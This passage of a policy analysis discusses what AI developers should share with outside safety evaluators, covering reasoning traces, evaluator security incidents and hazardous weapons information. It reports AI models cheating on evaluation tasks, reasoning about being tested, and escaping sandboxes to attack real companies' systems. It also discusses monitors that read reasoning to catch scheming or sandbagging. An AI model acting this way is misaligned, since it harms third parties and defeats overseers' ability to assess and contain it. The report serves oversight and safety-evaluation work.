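| Exchanges Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 110 times |
| Samples used for DeepSeek-R1's distilled models | 800,000 | 585 times |
| Exchanges Anthropic attributes to MiniMax | over 13 million | about 9,500 times |

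The evaluator's collection is tiny compared with those from the campaigns, and developers could reasonably conclude that distillers need far more than one evaluator holds. However, it is larger than the set that took s1 from solving 8 AIME problems to solving 15. Test suites contain hard, long tasks, so the evaluator has also done some of the selection that Muennighoff and colleagues found so useful. The evaluator's set is less useful in that it covers only 228 distinct tasks, each repeated six times, while s1 used 1,000 different questions.

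The comparison also depends on what counts as one item. A model working as an agent on a software task repeatedly reasons, runs a command and reads the result. If an average run has 50 such steps, the 1,368 runs contain 68,400 passages of reasoning. Anthropic counts exchanges, which are closer to single steps than to whole runs. Counted that way, the evaluator would hold nearly half as many items as the campaign attributed to DeepSeek collected.

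The traces may be especially valuable if the model is unreleased, because competitors can't yet query it. If Anthropic's defences work as well as it hopes, raw traces will become scarcer outside the company, and thieves will have more reason to target an evaluator's copy. Giving an evaluator only a small number of traces limits the damage from a leak, but a developer shouldn't rely on that to prevent one.

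Protection of the traces therefore depends on contracts, logging and security. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its agreements with evaluators, which make the outputs of unreleased models confidential and forbid evaluators to use confidential information for anything except their work for OpenAI. An evaluator that trained a model on the traces, or sold them to someone who did, would break the agreement. Anthropic's and Google's customer terms also forbid unauthorised distillation, and the campaigns still went ahead. But Anthropic was dealing with thousands of false identities, whereas an evaluator is identifiable, has signed a contract and needs a good reputation to get its next evaluation.

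Logging helps because evaluators usually receive traces through the developer's own servers. The developer can estimate how many requests a suite needs, set a limit somewhat above that, and ask questions if an evaluator expecting 1,368 runs starts its 20,000th. But the developer can't see what happens to the traces after the evaluator downloads them, so their safety then depends on the evaluator's security.

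### The access developers have already given

Developers have decided several times that these protections were good enough. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave several organisations direct access to the model's reasoning traces, with security controls. It said this allowed evaluators to find cases of scheming or deliberate underperformance "that might only be discernible through reading the chain-of-thought". OpenAI gave evaluators this access even though it had cited competitive advantage a year earlier to justify hiding traces from users.

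METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and those models' raw traces. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Google had published its warning about attempts to extract Gemini's reasoning four days before the assessment began, and Anthropic published its accusations a week after it began. Both companies were alarmed about distillation but still let METR read the traces of models that were, in at least some cases, more capable than those their customers could use.

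OpenAI did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol later in 2026. METR received raw traces through OpenAI's API under a standard non-disclosure agreement, along with a less restricted version of the model.

These cases weaken any claim that the risk of distillation makes it impossible to share raw traces with evaluators. They are weaker evidence of how a developer would treat an evaluator it knows less well, because METR has worked with these companies for years and participation in its pilot was voluntary. Companies could also leave without METR disclosing it, so outsiders can't tell whether another developer joined and then withdrew. The cases also don't prove that the traces stayed safe, since a leak might go unnoticed. But a developer that refuses raw traces to a comparable evaluator should be able to explain what is different about its model or the evaluator's security.

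### What evaluators found in the traces

METR used another AI model to review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The review also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to the assurance checklist made METR more confident that these results were not misleading.

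Traces can also show whether a model knew it was cheating. If a program passes its tests through a loophole because the model misunderstood the instructions, the evaluator should probably rewrite the task, but if the model understood the instructions and ignored them, the developer has a problem with the model. From traces in its evaluations, METR concluded that several models had known their shortcuts went against what the user wanted.

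METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated attempts in which the model cheated. The estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and 71 hours, with a very wide range of uncertainty, if it discarded them. METR considered none of these figures reliable.

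An evaluator could have detected some of this cheating without traces. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer, and a record of its actions would show that. METR doesn't list which of its findings came from the traces, but it reports that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its situation. Both are much harder to establish from actions.

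The most systematic comparison of monitoring with and without reasoning traces comes from a developer, OpenAI. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. Some tested whether a monitor (usually another AI model) could tell that a planted hint had changed the model's behaviour. Others tested whether the monitor could work out which steps the model had taken, or predict whether the model had cheated. In almost every setting, monitors that read the traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

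The researchers also asked the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used the hint. This helped the monitor, but less so when it saw only the model's reply and not the new trace preceding it. OpenAI's explanation is that models disclose little in their answers but more in their reasoning. This is a good argument against replacing raw traces with an interview of the model. OpenAI cautions that its tests may not reflect misbehaviour in real use. It also has an interest in the method's success, though its findings would oblige it to share more with evaluators.

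### Different traces for different readers

Developers have options between publishing raw traces and hiding them from everyone, and practice already varies. OpenAI could compare its own models with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in its monitoring study because ordinary users could see those two models' full traces. A March 2025 survey in *Policy Frameworks for Transparent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSeek returned traces to programmers who paid for access, while OpenAI charged for reasoning tokens that programmers couldn't see.

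Chen and colleagues propose three levels of access. Academic researchers would get raw traces if they signed agreements not to redistribute or sell them. Businesses would get restricted access under licence, with limits on the number of requests, hidden marks in the text to track leaks, and fines of up to 200% of the licence fee for violations. The general public would get a short, readable account of the reasoning, with a warning that it might be wrong.

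The proposal has no separate level for safety evaluators. The academic level is the closest, but it is too generous in letting researchers use the traces to develop small models, which is distillation, though for non-commercial purposes. An evaluator doesn't need to train a competing model. A developer could give it raw traces for its own test tasks, forbid training on them except where a test required it, and limit the number of traces to what the tests need. The evaluator could still do its job under these stricter terms.

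A developer might instead offer evaluators traces that it has edited to make them less useful for training another model. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, designed a method that removes the passages where the model talks to itself and reorders intermediate conclusions, but keeps the information people need to follow the argument. A 32-billion-parameter student model trained on the edited traces scored 46.88% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 54.17% for one trained on the originals.

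This could be a reasonable compromise for customers, who would see more than a brief summary, although the student still learned a fair amount. It suits evaluators badly because they need the self-talk that the editing removes, such as "this looks like a test". They also need the order of the steps, which can show whether the model worked out an answer or found it somewhere and invented the working later. A developer worried about volume would do better to give the evaluator fewer traces but leave them unedited. The evaluator could, for example, choose 200 of its 1,368 runs after seeing the scores, including the unexpected failures and the successes that look too good.

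## Whether evaluators can keep what they are shown secure

Every organisation that holds a copy of a trace or document is another place from which someone can steal or leak it. Even if everyone involved is honest, a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than the developer, and a thief will choose the easiest target.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has a 10% chance of losing a particular secret in a given year, and an evaluator with a copy has a 2% chance. If the two risks are independent, the chance that the secret gets out is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8%, so the evaluator adds 1.8 percentage points. Five such evaluators would raise the total to 18.6%, so a developer might accept one evaluator but hesitate over a fifth. The argument is weaker for a developer with poor security. If the developer had a 50% chance of losing the secret anyway, the first evaluator would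 add only one percentage point.

Developers can spend more on security than evaluators can. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). METR, one of the better-funded evaluators, announced on its website that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. That summer it hired a security lead and was planning to hire a full-time security engineer. But a developer also has far more staff, machines and customers to protect, so a larger security team doesn't necessarily make it safer than an evaluator.

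### Four different risks

"Security" covers at least four risks. Outsiders may break into the evaluator's systems and steal information. An employee with authorized access may deliberately leak it. Someone may disclose it by accident, for example by leaving a file public. Someone may also misuse the model itself. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who gets help with a cyberattack from a helpful-only model. An outsider with a stolen password could do the same.

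A security measure that works against one kind of breach may do nothing about another. For example, a strong login system stops many thieves but not an employee who logs in normally and then talks to a journalist.

### METR's safeguards

METR has published more about its precautions than most evaluators. *How We Protect Confidential Information*, dated 17 February 2026, describes six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed", which limits information to the people working on a project. Staff put the level at the start of document and chat channel names. Information about unreleased models, including what they can do and which developer made them, is among the most restricted. Staff refer to each of these models by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model they mean.

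New METR employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns them about less obvious slips, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or betting in a public prediction market on something they know about from work. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can reveal information, because it helps a listener narrow down which models METR does have.

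| METR's measure | Main risks it reduces | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality labels, codenames, and a block on sharing documents externally unless staff mark them for it | Accidental disclosure | Staff can still choose the wrong label |
| Silos, with a separate private copy of the code for each evaluation | Leaks by staff; also limits what a thief can reach | People inside the silo still know the secret |
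| Background and reference checks | Leaks by staff | People can change after METR hires them |
| Logins that resist phishing, approved devices, and a list of permitted software | Theft by outsiders | Machines that staff set up outside METR's systems |
| Only authorised researchers can query a model or read its transcripts | Leaks by staff; misuse of the model | An authorised researcher can still do both |
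| Central logs and automatic alerts | Theft and leaks by staff | Somebody has to recognise the warning |

These are METR's own descriptions, but it also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, which means an outside auditor has examined the design of its controls as of a particular date. METR doesn't mention a Type II report, which would also involve testing whether the controls worked over several months.

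### The incidents of March and May 2026

METR's controls failed in some respects soon afterwards. In *Update on Security at METR*, published on 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that it considers near misses.

In March an attacker stole an API key, which lets a program use a developer's models and bills the use to an account. A METR researcher had put the key on a personal rented server that ran AI agents. A login page was supposed to keep strangers out, but a flaw in the app, which the researcher had used AI to write, silently turned the login off. The attacker, who had probably been searching newly registered websites for mistakes like this, asked one of the agents for its key and got it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

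METR's login and device controls didn't help, because the server wasn't part of METR's systems. METR's monitoring missed the theft partly because evaluators routinely use models in huge volumes and see many odd error messages. There was also no bill to attract attention, and the developer offered no way to limit spending on the key. But because of the silos, the researcher had no access to sensitive material, so the stolen key worked only for models that anyone could buy access to.

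In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps for access to frontier models. The hackers used AI agents to look for weaknesses, tried passwords stolen from other sites and sent staff phishing messages. Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a tool for querying a database through its public transcript viewer. The tool was meant to return only public data, but a bug made it possible to reach unpublished evaluation results.

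That database should have held nothing sensitive, but by mistake it also contained some material from a category that METR uses for private models' outputs and hidden reasoning traces. An independent security researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline and paid a reward. METR had already switched the tool off once, after the tip, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

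METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. Its security consultant, Calif, checked the findings on the March incident and made its own assessment. In the May incident, METR says, the attackers probed the tool only in passing, and to get the transcripts they would have had to find the bug, exploit it, pick out the sensitive files and download them without triggering an error message. This is fairly convincing, but it relies on METR's records of what the attackers did, and METR has since expanded its logging of database queries.

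METR now keeps its public applications on separate infrastructure, so a mistake in one can't expose internal data. It reviews applications before researchers put them online, has tightened its rules on using METR keys on other machines, and has added spending alerts where it can. Its credentials also expire sooner.

The incidents give developers reason to be cautious. In May, a thief could in principle have read the kind of traces that developers fear competitors will use for distillation, and METR learned of the flaw from a stranger. But the incidents don't show that METR can't protect documents. The closest call happened because data was stored in the wrong place, and METR can prevent that by checking what it puts in each database.

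### Leaks from developers and their contractors

Developers already share sensitive material with many outsiders who aren't evaluators. In July 2025, a document belonging to Surge AI, a contractor that supplies people to write and grade training data, was found online, where it had accidentally been made public.

A more serious case involved Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used their access to the company's services to get into the model's protected environment, then let in a small group of unauthorised users. This was misuse of model access, and no evaluator was involved.

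Information can also leave through a developer's own staff. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, partly in work that involved an outside evaluation organisation, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking openly about risks. OpenAI denied firing them for raising concerns and said it had found a "significant breach of trust", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. OpenAI hasn't published the details, so outsiders can't judge how serious the breach was. Neither article reports that an evaluator passed anything on.

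Far more people work for AI developers and their contractors than for evaluators, so developers and contractors would have more leaks even if everyone were equally careful. These cases therefore don't show that an employee or contractor is a greater security risk than an evaluator. A fair comparison would need the number of leaks, the number of people with access and the sensitivity of what they held, and nobody has published these figures.

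Published cases are also a poor sample, because organisations differ in what they disclose. METR reported two incidents in which it believes nothing sensitive got out. Google learned in July 2026 that its Gemini models had broken into real companies' systems, but didn't disclose this until the *Wall Street Journal* asked, as Willison (2026) notes. Judging organisations by their number of public reports would penalise those that are most open about their failures.

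The cases do show that developers' systems aren't perfectly secure even before evaluators get access. A developer that gives a contractor's staff access to certain material but refuses it to an evaluator with stricter controls needs a reason other than security.

### Evaluators as part of the developer's security boundary

Until the summer of 2026, the argument was mostly about whether evaluators could keep information confidential. It then became clear that they also had to contain the models they were testing.

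Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes incidents in test environments run by Irregular, one of Anthropic's evaluation partners. Anthropic had asked Claude models to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into fictional companies' computers, and had told them that they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the models did have access, and in three incidents, the earliest in April, they broke into the systems of real organisations.

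In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

No one stole any of Anthropic's secrets. The evaluations ran on infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive internal systems, and the victims were companies unconnected to the test. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed the open connection for months. Anthropic found it only after OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to review 141,006 past runs.

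An evaluator's test environment is therefore part of the developer's security boundary, the set of systems that must work properly to keep the developer's models safely contained. Anthropic had spent months strengthening its own systems but later admitted, "What this work missed was evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all."

Large and careful evaluators had this problem too. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model a connection. When Anthropic checked its own recent evaluations, it also found several misconfigured environments that models had made use of, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to escape from an environment that was supposed to be sealed.

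Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- By default, the test runs in a hardened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator checks this before every evaluation and keeps the API keys outside the sandbox.
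- Before the test, the model tries to escape from the sandbox under close human supervision. The evaluator also confirms that the task is solvable, because a model that can't reach its intended target may go looking for another.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are allowed. It gives limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") and not as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be false.
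- A monitor follows the model's thinking, actions and network traffic during the test. If the model goes beyond its limits, the monitor alerts a person and ends the run.

Anthropic has resumed outside cyber evaluations on these terms and says it also follows them internally. The terms are sensible, and some would help against ordinary theft. In March, for example, METR's attacker got the key by asking an agent that was running on the server that held it. If the key had been stored elsewhere, the agent couldn't have revealed it, although the attacker might still have been able to use the model through the agent.

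The monitoring condition also weakens one argument for secrecy. An evaluator can't monitor a model's reasoning without seeing it, so in these tests better security requires the developer to share reasoning traces.

### Running a model and reading about it

None of these practices applies to an evaluator who only reads documents. In the third incident, one of Anthropic's models scanned 9,000 internet addresses for a way in. That danger comes from running a model, and reading a risk report doesn't create it. The July incidents are therefore not a good reason for a developer to withhold its training records.

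Documents carry a different risk, because nobody can take back a leaked one. A developer can cancel a stolen key within minutes of discovering the theft, although the thief in METR's case had access for three weeks. The harm from a leaked document depends on what it contains and how long that information remains useful.

Some documents are nearly as sensitive as the systems they describe. In March 2026 a METR employee finished a three-week search that found several new weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In *Red-Teaming Anthropic's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, METR (2026) explains that Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while a redacted version went to only some METR staff. An attacker who obtained the full report before Anthropic fixed the weaknesses could have used it to avoid detection.

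### Which material needs the most protection

The security argument is strongest for a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and the developer can't shut down the stolen copy. But evaluators rarely need to hold the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can examine some of a model's internals through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

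Keys to unreleased or unsafeguarded models also need strict protection. The developer can provide much of this itself by making keys expire quickly, limiting them to approved machines and capping their use. The developer was partly responsible for the lack of a spending limit on METR's stolen key.

Unpatched weaknesses deserve the same care, but usually only until the developer fixes them, because the details are then less useful to an attacker. In May, two months after the original announcement, METR published more detailed findings from its work at Anthropic. Withholding documents would not have removed the risk of a leak, because METR discovered the weaknesses itself. Anthropic could have avoided that risk only by refusing the test, and then it would not have known about the weaknesses.

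The argument is weakest for training summaries and internal test results. Nobody can break into a computer with a sentence stating that the developer never scored reasoning traces. If it leaked, the harm would be commercial or embarrassing, and the developer should defend its secrecy on those grounds. (Some internal results include dangerous technical details, which the developer can remove without withholding the scores.)

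METR's own classification seems to support the opposite view, because it puts information about architectures and training processes in its most sensitive category, above keys to unreleased models. This ranking probably reflects how much METR's partners care about such information as intellectual property. The category is also very broad, since it would cover both a complete description of a training process and a one-line answer about it.

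Anthropic withholds architecture details from the METR staff working in its offices. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Its concern is more about competitors than attackers. METR's team at Anthropic is already siloed, even from METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects, which should reduce the risk of leaks.

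A developer worried about an evaluator's security can set conditions instead of refusing access. Charnock and colleagues list measures that other industries use, including personnel screening, accounts that expire automatically, logs of every file opened, and on-site reading rooms for auditors. The conditions should be stricter for more sensitive material. A non-disclosure agreement, a short list of named readers and secure logins would probably be enough for a training summary. Anthropic evidently trusted METR with more sensitive material than that when it supplied the unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that METR (2026) reviewed in March.

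For raw traces from an unreleased model, the developer could also require separate storage, regular tests by outside security experts and prompt notice of any breach. An evaluator that runs models without their usual safeguards should also meet containment rules like Anthropic's. In each case, the developer could ask for evidence that the controls work in practice, such as a SOC 2 Type II report or the results of a recent simulated attack.

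These requirements cost money, and strict ones could shut out new evaluators in a field that has very few. A small biology group may be excellent at designing tests but unable to pay for a security team. It could still read documents at the developer's office, work on the developer's hardware, or use a secure enclave, which is isolated hardware that runs agreed code on private data. The developer would then do more of the security work and have more control over how the evaluator does its job.

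Developers could also publish their minimum security standards for evaluators. OpenAI's terms with Apollo let OpenAI withhold material because of "security risk", but an evaluator can't fix a weakness that the developer hasn't named. With a published standard, the evaluator would know what to improve. If the evaluator met the standard and the developer still refused to share material, the developer would have to give another reason.

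## Hazardous information about weapons, attacks and safeguards

Hazardous information is true information that could help someone cause serious harm if it spread. A developer that shares a trade secret mostly risks its own money, and it can decide to take that risk. If it shares information that helps someone make a weapon, strangers suffer the harm, and suing whoever leaked the information doesn't help them. Developers can therefore reasonably be stricter with hazardous information than with trade secrets.

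The argument covers details of tests about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, descriptions of safeguards and their weak points, and test questions that become useless if a future model trains on them.

### Tests about weapons

Evaluators test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon by asking it the sort of questions that person might ask. The questions, the correct answers and the model's replies can all be hazardous, but some tests are much more sensitive than others. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* compares several. One, WMDP, covers generally hazardous knowledge in the style of a textbook. Another, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio designed, targets the tacit, practical knowledge needed to create an animal pathogen. The VCT's answers are more sensitive because they would put in writing what virologists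 often learn only by working in a laboratory, whereas the answers to a textbook quiz add little to what a library already holds.

A small group with some scientific training but no expert to consult would probably gain the most from such answers. Developers also worry about state weapons programmes, even though these have their own experts. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes, and warns that sophisticated users disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research.

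Publication carries the most risk because a developer can't choose its readers. In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. In one, a grant application presented its researchers as civilians although the work was linked to a military institute. Anthropic shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate. It withheld the institutions, countries and specific techniques from the public, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*.

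Readers can understand the report without the techniques, but they can't judge for themselves how dangerous the work was. Anthropic had outside specialists read the report before its release. One of them, the microbiologist Susan Monarez, told reporters that it gave real-world evidence for existing concerns, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Her opinion is some evidence of the danger, but another specialist in the same article points out that nobody knows whether the military-linked research was meant for a weapon.

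### Safeguards and their weaknesses

A developer's safeguards against misuse include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (separate models that block dangerous requests and answers) and watching accounts for suspicious behaviour. Disclosing that a classifier screens biology questions does little harm, but a list of the requests it misses would help anyone with an account evade it, including people who could not have found the gaps themselves.

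Developers can say a lot about this subject without publishing such a list. The public version of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a section on whether highly effective universal jailbreaks are available and how the company deals with them. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards on a wide range of questions. The report also redacts one appendix entirely.

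Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out weaknesses in the company's safeguards to keep them out of search indexes and training data, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Search indexes are presumably a concern because people could use them to find the weaknesses. The mention of training data suggests a further concern that a future model could learn where the safeguards are weak. If some of the safeguards monitor the model itself, it might use that knowledge to avoid them.

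Developers can be more open about weaknesses they have fixed. The August report disclosed that Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons had not run on 133 million chats with contractors between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had closed the gap before publishing, so the disclosure was embarrassing but of no use to attackers. The same chapter still redacts one incident. A developer that withholds details of an old weakness as hazardous should be able to say why they are still dangerous, for example because the same trick works on other companies' models.

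### Test questions and future training data

Some test material is harmless to readers but loses its value if a model trains on it. Suppose a model can answer 40% of the questions on a 100-question test. If 30 of the questions leak into its training data with their answers, and the model memorises them, it will get those 30 right and about 28 of the other 70. Its score rises from 40% to about 58%, and the evaluator overestimates what it can do.

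Leaked test questions can also make a dangerous model look safe. A developer that knew the questions could train the model to refuse or fail them, which would lower its score without removing the dangerous ability. It might also do this by accident if its staff used the questions as examples of what the model should refuse.

In its published principles, SecureBio describes several precautions against both problems. It keeps holdout sets, which are separate tasks that it never shows to anyone outside the organisation, and regularly compares a model's results on these with its results on the other tasks. In the example above, the model would score 58 on the leaked test and about 40 on an equally difficult holdout set, and the gap would reveal the leak. SecureBio forbids companies to train on any part of its evaluations. It also gives them only summary statistics, so that they can't work out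 which tasks to optimise for.

Another precaution is the canary string, a unique sequence of characters that the author puts in every copy of a document. Developers who want to respect it search their training data for the string and delete any document that contains it. Evaluators can ask a finished model to complete the string. If it can, it has almost certainly trained on something that contained the string, though perhaps not on the test questions themselves.

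SecureBio puts canary strings in its evaluations and looks for tasks that may have leaked onto the public internet. These markers are easy to add, but they work only if the developer's filter catches the documents that contain them, and they are lost when someone copies a question without the string, translates it or posts a screenshot. BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks, accidentally got into GPT-4's training data even though it carried a canary string. Markers also don't stop a person from reading the document, so they can't replace redaction for information about weapons.

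Evaluators write many of these tests, so they usually have more reason to hide the questions from developers than developers have to hide them from evaluators. A developer with its own private test has reason to worry about copies, but it can let an evaluator read the questions on its premises.

### When the argument applies to an evaluator

A developer may have three good reasons to withhold hazardous information even from an evaluator who won't publish it.

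An evaluator may lack a security clearance, which is a government's permission to read classified information, granted after a background investigation. This matters most for nuclear weapons, because governments classify much of what an evaluator would need to judge a model's answers about them. A non-disclosure agreement with the developer can't replace the clearance. FedScoop reports that an office of the US Department of Homeland Security has suggested training evaluators who pass background checks or hold clearances on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, including specific high-risk materials. This would let more private evaluators work on such questions. However, clearances take time, usually go only to citizens, and come with government limits on what the evaluator may publish.

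An evaluator may also not need the withheld information. Someone investigating whether a model hides its intentions can usually do so without the answers to a virology test. Anthropic's policy requires the company to disclose that it has made redactions and lets it divide the unredacted text among several outside reviewers, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). For the August report, METR reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research, and SecureBio reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons. Splitting a report this way limits what any one organisation could leak, but a reviewer may miss a problem that only shows up when someone reads two chapters together.

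Finally, the evaluator may have poor security. The bug that exposed METR's database in May would have been far more serious if the files had contained weapons-related instructions and the attackers had found them.

### Evaluators often know more than the developer

In biology, the evaluator often already has the dangerous knowledge that all three reasons assume it would learn from the developer. Anthropic uses SecureBio's VCT to track how well Claude troubleshoots virology problems. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) write in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its staff in 2025 and includes virology specialists. It makes little sense to withhold the biology in a developer's test results from such a team for fear that it might learn something dangerous, since the team may well have written the questions.

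OpenAI similarly relied on outside knowledge when it tested ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model, then score how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. Because the specialists brought the scenarios, OpenAI didn't need to show them any dangerous ones.

The counter-argument is weaker for safeguards, because here the developer would be telling the evaluator something new. A virologist may know far more about viruses than a developer does but not know which requests get past the developer's classifiers. OpenAI has shared this kind of information too. Before it released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. Over several weeks it showed outside assessors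 the details of the method and records of the tests, and it changed the final process in response to their advice. This let the assessors judge whether OpenAI had tried hard enough to produce a dangerous model, which they couldn't have done from the scores.

Evaluators also keep some hazardous material from developers. SecureBio runs private tests for companies without giving them the solutions or other scoring information. In one trial, the UK's AI Security Institute used a secure enclave so that the developer couldn't read its biology questions. OpenAI says it offers evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it doesn't store what they send to the model.

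Keeping the questions private protects the tests, but the developer then has to trust the evaluator's marking. If SecureBio reports that a model got 45% of the private questions right, the developer can't check whether the answer key contains errors. Evaluators often have to rely on developers' unsupported claims in the same way.

### Government evaluators

Governments can test models using staff with security clearances and knowledge that no private evaluator may lawfully hold. The main government bodies that test frontier models are the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI and Anthropic work with both.

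In a September 2025 post about this work, Anthropic said it had given the two institutes' testers details of its safeguards' design and vulnerabilities it had already documented. The testers found further weaknesses, one of which led Anthropic to restructure part of its system. A tester who knows the design can go straight to the parts that look fragile rather than risk spending the whole evaluation rediscovering known problems. The institutes could therefore judge more reliably how well the safeguards would hold up against a skilled attacker. The public learned that the testing had improved the safeguards, but could not tell how many weaknesses remained.

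Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published with the model in 2025, says that the company doesn't run its own evaluations of nuclear and radiological risk. Since February 2024, it has worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear weapons stockpile. The agency tests the models and gives Anthropic only high-level results and guidance, to protect sensitive nuclear information.

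The NNSA can judge whether a model's answer is correct and whether it goes beyond public information, which neither Anthropic nor METR can do with confidence. But Anthropic doesn't publish the results of the agency's tests, so outsiders know only that the tests take place and influence the company's safeguards. They have to trust the agency's judgement and trust Anthropic to act on it. The government could reduce this problem at little risk by publishing a one-line conclusion, such as whether the model gave significant help beyond public sources, although even that might tell an adversary which model to try.

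### SecureBio's review of the weapons chapter

On 15 October 2026, SecureBio was still reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, CNA reports. SecureBio had already published a pilot review of the previous report. It has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

A reviewer with the right background can judge whether Anthropic's evidence supports its risk rating, and whether the tests resemble the problems a weapon-maker would face. A reviewer who sees the redacted text can also say whether it contains anything material. Reviewers would find it harder to confirm from a chapter that the company ran the tests properly, or that nobody misused the models during the eleven months when the classifiers were off for contractors. SecureBio would need test records and a way to search the contractors'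 chats to check those claims.

Under its redaction principles, SecureBio withholds hazardous material if it appears in BioTIER, a set of biology requests for models to refuse, or if academics, civil society groups or governments advise withholding it. Developers may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information but have no authority to cut results that make their models look bad. When SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions.

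These rules are useful because someone other than the developer decides what is hazardous. But they can't help readers if Anthropic withholds approval for the whole review. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

### What the public can still read

Advice on good reporting often conflicts with secrecy about weapons. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, tells evaluators to document their metrics, datasets and protocols transparently. But publishing the whole dataset for a test about pathogens could be dangerous, so authors have to decide which parts readers need.

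*STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, is the most detailed attempt to do this. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Developers can use it as a checklist of what to disclose about a test, including how they ran it and how the results influenced their decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a similar proposal in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025). It recommends publishing one sample question from each test, with hazardous details such as the name of the virus removed, and reporting the biology expertise of any human participants.

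*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed et al., 2025) uses STREAM to compare the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included useful details that the others left out, but all three were weak on examples of test material and on the conditions under which the model was tested. Hazard might partly explain the lack of examples, but it mostly doesn't explain the lack of detail about test conditions, since knowing how many attempts or which tools a model had brings a reader no closer to making a weapon.

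An outside expert can use a report that follows STREAM to judge whether a test was sensible and whether the conclusion follows from the scores. The expert still can't check that the sample question is typical, that the answer key is right or that the developer reported the scores accurately. STREAM sets standards for reporting, so a developer could describe a poor test in full and still comply.

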